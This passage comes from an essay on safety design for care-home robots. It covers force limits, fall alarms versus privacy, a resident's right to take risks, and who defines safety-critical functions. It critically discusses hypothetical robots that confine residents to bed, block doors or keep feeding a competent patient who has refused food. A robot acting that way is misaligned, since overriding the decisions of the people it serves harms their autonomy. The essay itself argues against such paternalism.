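F is the force on the person, and Fₘₐₓ is the most the designers allow. A negative margin means the robot has exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit on a resident's upper arm is 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg. She starts to slip, and only a grip of 180 newtons will hold her. The margin for holding her is −0.2, so the robot must either exceed the force limit or let her fall.

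Adding an exception for slipping to the limit would remove this conflict, and designers should certainly do so. The exception assumes that a bruised arm is better than a fall. Most people would agree, so designers can make that choice beforehand, although they might need a different limit for someone with very fragile bones. Pagliarani and colleagues say that acceptable limits depend on the person and the situation. Designers are less likely to foresee every combination of faults. For example, ALMI's rules did not allow for a smoke alarm sounding after the user had refused help.

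For uncertain cases, Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that the robot calculate a cautious estimate of each action's margin. In tests, the real margin should fall below this estimate no more than a set share of the time, such as 5%. The robot takes an action only if its estimate is above zero, and otherwise uses a fallback that designers have defined. When a resident is slipping, holding on and letting go may both fail this test, and the fallback is then only the least harmful option available.

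More caution does not necessarily make the lift safer. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may stop or withdraw too often to be useful, and each needless stop during a lift leaves the resident suspended. They also argue that the robot should plan for safety from the start, because a filter that acts only at a safety limit may intervene abruptly or have no safe command left. A lifting robot should therefore check its battery, its grip and the path to the wheelchair before it lifts the resident out of bed.

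### The right to take risks

People accept danger to do things they care about, such as walking to the garden on unsteady legs. In care work, this freedom is called the *dignity of risk*. Participants in the focus groups that discussed Louis doubted that a robot should limit an older person's freedom to take risks with her own health, for example by smoking, drinking or not exercising. But they would not have let Louis switch off his fall alert.

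In the replies collected by Poulsen and colleagues, Fabio Fossa gives the example of a robot that safely goes on feeding a patient of sound judgement who has decided to stop eating. Safety does not obviously come first here. A safety layer that checked the spoon's pressure and the food's temperature would detect no fault. Adding nutrition to the safety functions would make the patient's situation worse, because the robot would then have to overrule her refusal.

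In Poulsen and Burmeister's example, a robot confines patients to bed because it treats preventing harm as a goal. A limit on force restricts what the robot does, but a robot with the goal of preventing harm can nearly always reduce a person's risk a little further by restricting what she does. If a resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each time she walks, a robot that counts only falls will always rank keeping her in bed above letting her walk.

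Designers can avoid much of this danger by writing safety functions as limits on the robot's own movements. Adding more fixed values would not be enough. Poulsen and Burmeister give safety, freedom, comfort and wellbeing as examples of fixed values. Confining a person to keep them safe would therefore violate at least one other fixed value, and their robot is not allowed to choose between fixed values.

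There is a serious case for letting safety win anyway. People sometimes refuse help because they are depressed, confused or under pressure from a relative, and a robot can't reliably tell when that is the reason. Death from refusing food is also irreversible. A nurse caring for Fossa's patient would ask why the patient had stopped eating, and probably call a doctor, rather than simply put the spoon away.

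But the robot can give staff time to ask without force-feeding the patient. It can stop when she turns her head away, tell a nurse immediately, and offer food again at the next meal. Staff can usually find out whether she is confused before a missed meal does much harm, and if her decision is sound, nobody has fed her against her will. Similarly, a robot could warn an unsteady resident about the garden path and offer to walk beside her, without blocking the door.

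Designers also have to decide how cautious the robot should be on someone else's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lara Buchak argues that anyone deciding for another person should use that person's attitude to risk, if it is known. On this view, the robot should treat a bold resident and a nervous one differently even when they are equally likely to fall. Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious than the person would be.

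Neither view allows a resident to accept risks for her neighbours. Poulsen's self-driving wheelchair should stop its user from hitting somebody else, but the case for locking her out of the controls is much weaker if she risks only bruising her own toe.

### Safety functions that need to watch

Some safety functions use sensors that a privacy setting need not affect. *Care-O-bot 4 Safety*, a manual page for a service robot, describes laser scanners that scan all the way around the robot's base and stop it immediately when they detect a nearby obstacle. The page lists the cameras separately, as sensors for recognising the surroundings. If a resident asked the robot to turn its cameras off, it should still be able to stop before hitting her.

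A fall alarm works only if it can observe the person it protects. When a resident at risk of falling asks for privacy in the bathroom, the robot may switch off its camera and microphone or wait down the hall. The alarm program keeps running but has nothing to analyse. Nobody has changed its code or limits, and an inspection of the safety computer would find no fault.

Suppose the alarm detects 95% of falls within its view, and 30% of her falls happen in the bathroom. If it cannot observe her there, it will detect only 66.5% of all her falls. An engineer who found a defect with the same effect would probably take the robot out of service. The value software has caused the same loss of protection by selecting behaviour C, which was to leave and report nothing.

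Designers could give the fall alarm a sensor that privacy settings do not switch off, such as a pressure mat or a radar that detects movement without taking pictures. Its usefulness depends on how often it raises false alarms as well as how often it misses falls. Suppose the user goes to the bathroom seven times a day and falls there twice a year, and the sensor detects 90% of falls but mistakes 1% of ordinary visits for falls. In a year it will raise about two real alarms and 26 false ones. If someone comes in after every alarm, the false ones will still intrude on her privacy, even though the sensor takes no pictures.

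The robot could first ask through the door whether she is all right, and switch on its microphone only to hear the answer. Staff would still have to go in whenever she did not answer, since she might be unconscious. If she answered after nine in ten false alarms, they would walk in on her needlessly about three times a year.

These figures are invented, and a care home would need real ones before relying on such a sensor. Tests with healthy volunteers dropping onto a mattress would be poor evidence of how well it detects a frail person sliding slowly down a wall. Pagliarani and colleagues want developers to compare a system's confidence with how often it is right, and to test it with noise, blocked views and conditions outside its training data. For a bathroom sensor, that would mean testing with steam, dropped towels and walking frames, and over several months of use by older people. The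 results should include false alarms per resident as well as the share of falls detected, because a sensor that raised the alarm at everything would also have a high detection rate.

**Data that never leaves the safety layer.** A safety computer could analyse camera images, send staff only the message "possible fall", and delete the pictures. Kim and colleagues' fall-detection software is similar. A camera captures more detail than a pressure mat, so the alarm may be more accurate. But the camera still films the resident, who may feel watched. She also has to trust that the pictures never leave the computer, which is easier if its only outgoing connection is too simple to carry an image.

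Asking for the resident's consent beforehand lets her decide whether to accept a gap in her protection, though it doesn't make the alarm more accurate. For this to be a real choice, the robot has to tell her that it can't detect a fall while the camera is off. It could offer a substitute, such as knocking after 15 minutes. Consent goes out of date, so the robot should ask her again whenever her health changes.

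Software can check what would be lost before it switches a sensor off. *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025) describes a robot that saves energy by choosing which sensors to keep powered. The robot incurs a penalty whenever the predicted error in its position exceeds a set limit, and its designers choose how often this may happen in the long run. A care robot could handle a request for privacy similarly. If the pressure mat is working, the robot turns the camera off at once. If not, it first tells the resident what protection she would lose. The check on the mat should be strict, because a penalty would let the robot give up her fall alarm whenever the other benefits were large enough.

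If a missed fall alarm leaves a resident on the floor for hours, her injuries may get worse. The alarm therefore affects her safety, although designers could also argue that it is only a service, which she may decline like any other, and that the true safety functions remain independent. The brakes do remain independent, but that does not reduce the risk from a missed alarm.

### Who decides what is safety-critical

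At present, manufacturers mostly decide which risks are unacceptable through a risk assessment. As Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, describes it, the manufacturer sets out who will use the machine, for which tasks and in what conditions, then identifies the hazards and estimates how severe and how likely the harm could be. The result is a list of unacceptable risks and an estimate of how far to reduce each one. Engineers can measure how often a robot drops things, but no measurement shows which risks are unacceptable. Residents have little say in that judgement if they join only after the experts have finished.

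The length of the list also depends on what counts as a hazard. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) starts from a machinery standard that defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, then classifies hazards as physical, psychological, operational or consequential. If psychological hazards count, filming a resident in the bathroom could be unsafe. Safety would then be a reason both to watch her and to leave her alone, so calling something a safety function would no longer settle what the robot should do.

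| Situation | Narrow list: injuries caused by the robot's own movements | Broad list: any injury the robot could help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The resident wants to be alone in the bathroom | She can send the robot away | The robot has to monitor her |
| A patient of sound judgement refuses food | The robot stops and tells staff | The robot may have to keep feeding her |
| An unsteady resident walks to the garden | The robot must not knock her over | The robot may have to stop her |
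| Engineers check pairs of functions for conflicts | 6 pairs, if the list has 4 functions | 66 pairs, if the list has 12 functions |

A narrow list of fixed safety functions is easier to verify and leaves more decisions to the resident, but a careless setting or a mistake about what she wants could leave her without a fall alarm. A broad list protects her from such errors but takes away choices she may be entitled to make. The Andersons avoid this choice by weighing harm against other duties, but give up the guarantee that a fixed limit provides.

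A reasonable compromise is to keep the list of unchangeable limits narrow and add a separate list of protective services, such as fall alarms and emergency calls. Regulators and engineers should have the most influence over the first list, since a robot with bad brakes can injure people who never agreed to have it around. Residents and carers should help write the second. Only the resident, or someone entitled to act for her, could decline one of these services, and the value software could not switch it off as a side effect of another choice. She could still send the robot away at the bathroom door, but it would first have to tell her that it could not detect a fall from outside.
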